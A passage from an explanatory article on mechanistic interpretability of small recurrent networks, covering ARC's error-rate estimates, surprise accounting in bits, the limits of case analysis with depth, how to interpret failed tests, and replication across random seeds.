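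This is enough to calculate the error rate. On a plane with axes x_1 and x_2, the network's dividing line is tilted slightly from the correct diagonal, and mistakes occur only in the thin slivers between the two lines. A relative mismatch of ε tilts the line by about ε/2 radians, and there are two slivers, one for each sign of x_1. Random pairs from a standard normal distribution are equally likely to lie in every direction, so the error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle:

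```
2 × (ε/2) / 2π  =  ε / 2π  =  1 / (2π × 2^11)  ≈  1 / 13,000
```

The measured error rate is very close to the calculated one. The calculation takes only a handful of operations, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match its precision. ARC's hand-built version has α = β = 1, which eliminates the third case and so all the errors.

#### Surprise accounting

A good estimate could still rest on a long list of unexplained coincidences. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures this with

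```
total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation
```

in bits, where an outcome with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits. One example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is a coin toss that happened to come up "true", so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times in four on random inputs, costs 1 bit and lowers the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other explains every output. Checking that pattern gate by gate brings the total to 23 bits.

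For the trained two-unit network, the count is as follows:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each recurrent weight is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which number has the larger coefficient in the four cases with one active unit | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2^11 in the two cases with both units active | 22 |

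The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the calculation is nearly exact. The third row follows from the second in the formulas above, so 36 bits may be enough. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the bits of optimisation that training used to select it. Training probably had to make the coefficients match, so 40 bits is plausibly about right, but nobody has measured the optimisation independently.

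#### Why it breaks down with depth

The analysis checks one case for each pattern of active and inactive units. The two-unit network has four on-off values over its two steps, and only 6 of the 16 possible patterns occur. ARC's 16-unit network has 160 such values over ten steps, which allows about 10^48 patterns. Most of them may never occur, but the number that do can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Checking every pattern that occurs would soon take more bits than storing the weights, and more computation than sampling.

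ARC's four-unit network reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to reduce the number of cases, and the resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC has no comparable estimate for the 16-unit network and would regard one as a major breakthrough.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes ARC's method for wide random networks, which carries approximate statistics of the activations, such as their means and covariances, from layer to layer instead of listing cases. With four layers of 256 units, this was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on depth divided by width, raised to a power that increases as the method tracks more detailed statistics. That ratio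 is about 0.016 in their example. A 16-unit recurrent network that reads ten numbers resembles a network with ten layers of 16 units, so its ratio is about 0.6. Small recurrent networks, which are easy to search exhaustively, may therefore be among the hardest for this method, even before accounting for their trained weights.

When ARC announced a public contest in June 2026 to improve these estimates, it still described even tiny trained networks as challenging. The contest uses random networks. The deadline for its second phase is 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

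### What a failure means

A failed test doesn't always refute the proposed mechanism, because each test has its own requirements:

| Test | What it demands | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | a named variable and a predicted output for each swap | the variable is absent, lies partly outside the chosen subspace, or the mixed state is unnatural |
| Assigning roles | a prediction for each group, including when it acts | the role is wrong, the group is incomplete, or other units compensate |
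| Extracting a program | hidden states that form clear clusters, and near-perfect accuracy | the network uses continuous values, or noise has spoiled a few entries |
| Estimating accuracy | the weights, an exact description of the inputs, and an account of every error that matters | the explanation omits something, or its approximations are too rough |

Of these tests, program extraction is the least informative about the network when it fails. Extraction failed only narrowly on many of the 30 unsolved tasks, and Michaud and colleagues note that a person could sometimes see the right formula in a table with a few wrong entries. A failed swap of part of the hidden state is more informative if swapping the whole state succeeds, because that shows the network responds to transplanted states and the problem lies in the chosen part.

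Of these tests, only estimating accuracy requires explaining the network's mistakes. A count that transfers correctly in 94.6% of swaps supports the up-down program but does not explain the other 5.4%. However, an estimate can be right by luck if two errors cancel, so it needs checking on more than one network.

### Repeating the test on other networks

Repeating a test on networks trained from different random seeds, which set the starting weights, shows whether a mechanism is typical of the task or specific to one network. Units with the same role will have different numbers in different networks, so the researcher has to compare roles, variables or programs. The researcher should also repeat the whole search for each network, because a map learned on one can't be expected to fit another.

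The number of seeds limits what a test can show about how common a mechanism is. Grant and colleagues trained five networks for each condition. If only 55% of trained networks used a mechanism, all five would still show it about 5% of the time, so five successes are good evidence only that more than about half of such networks use it. Lakretz and colleagues studied 20 Italian-language networks, and success in all 20 would be equally good evidence that more than about 86% do. Individual results matter too, because an average score of 80% could come from five partial successes or from four perfect scores and a zero.

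Michaud and colleagues also trained five networks of each size, but they kept the smallest size at which at least one network reached perfect accuracy. This is a sensible way to find a readable program, but it doesn't show that most networks trained on the task would have learned the same one.

For mechanistic estimates, ARC recommends averaging the squared error over networks trained from different seeds. A check that takes less compute is to add enough noise to one network's weights to change its accuracy noticeably, then see whether the estimate changes with it. This can reveal that an estimate was accurate only by chance, but because the noisy copies all come from one trained network, it can't show whether training would find the same mechanism again.
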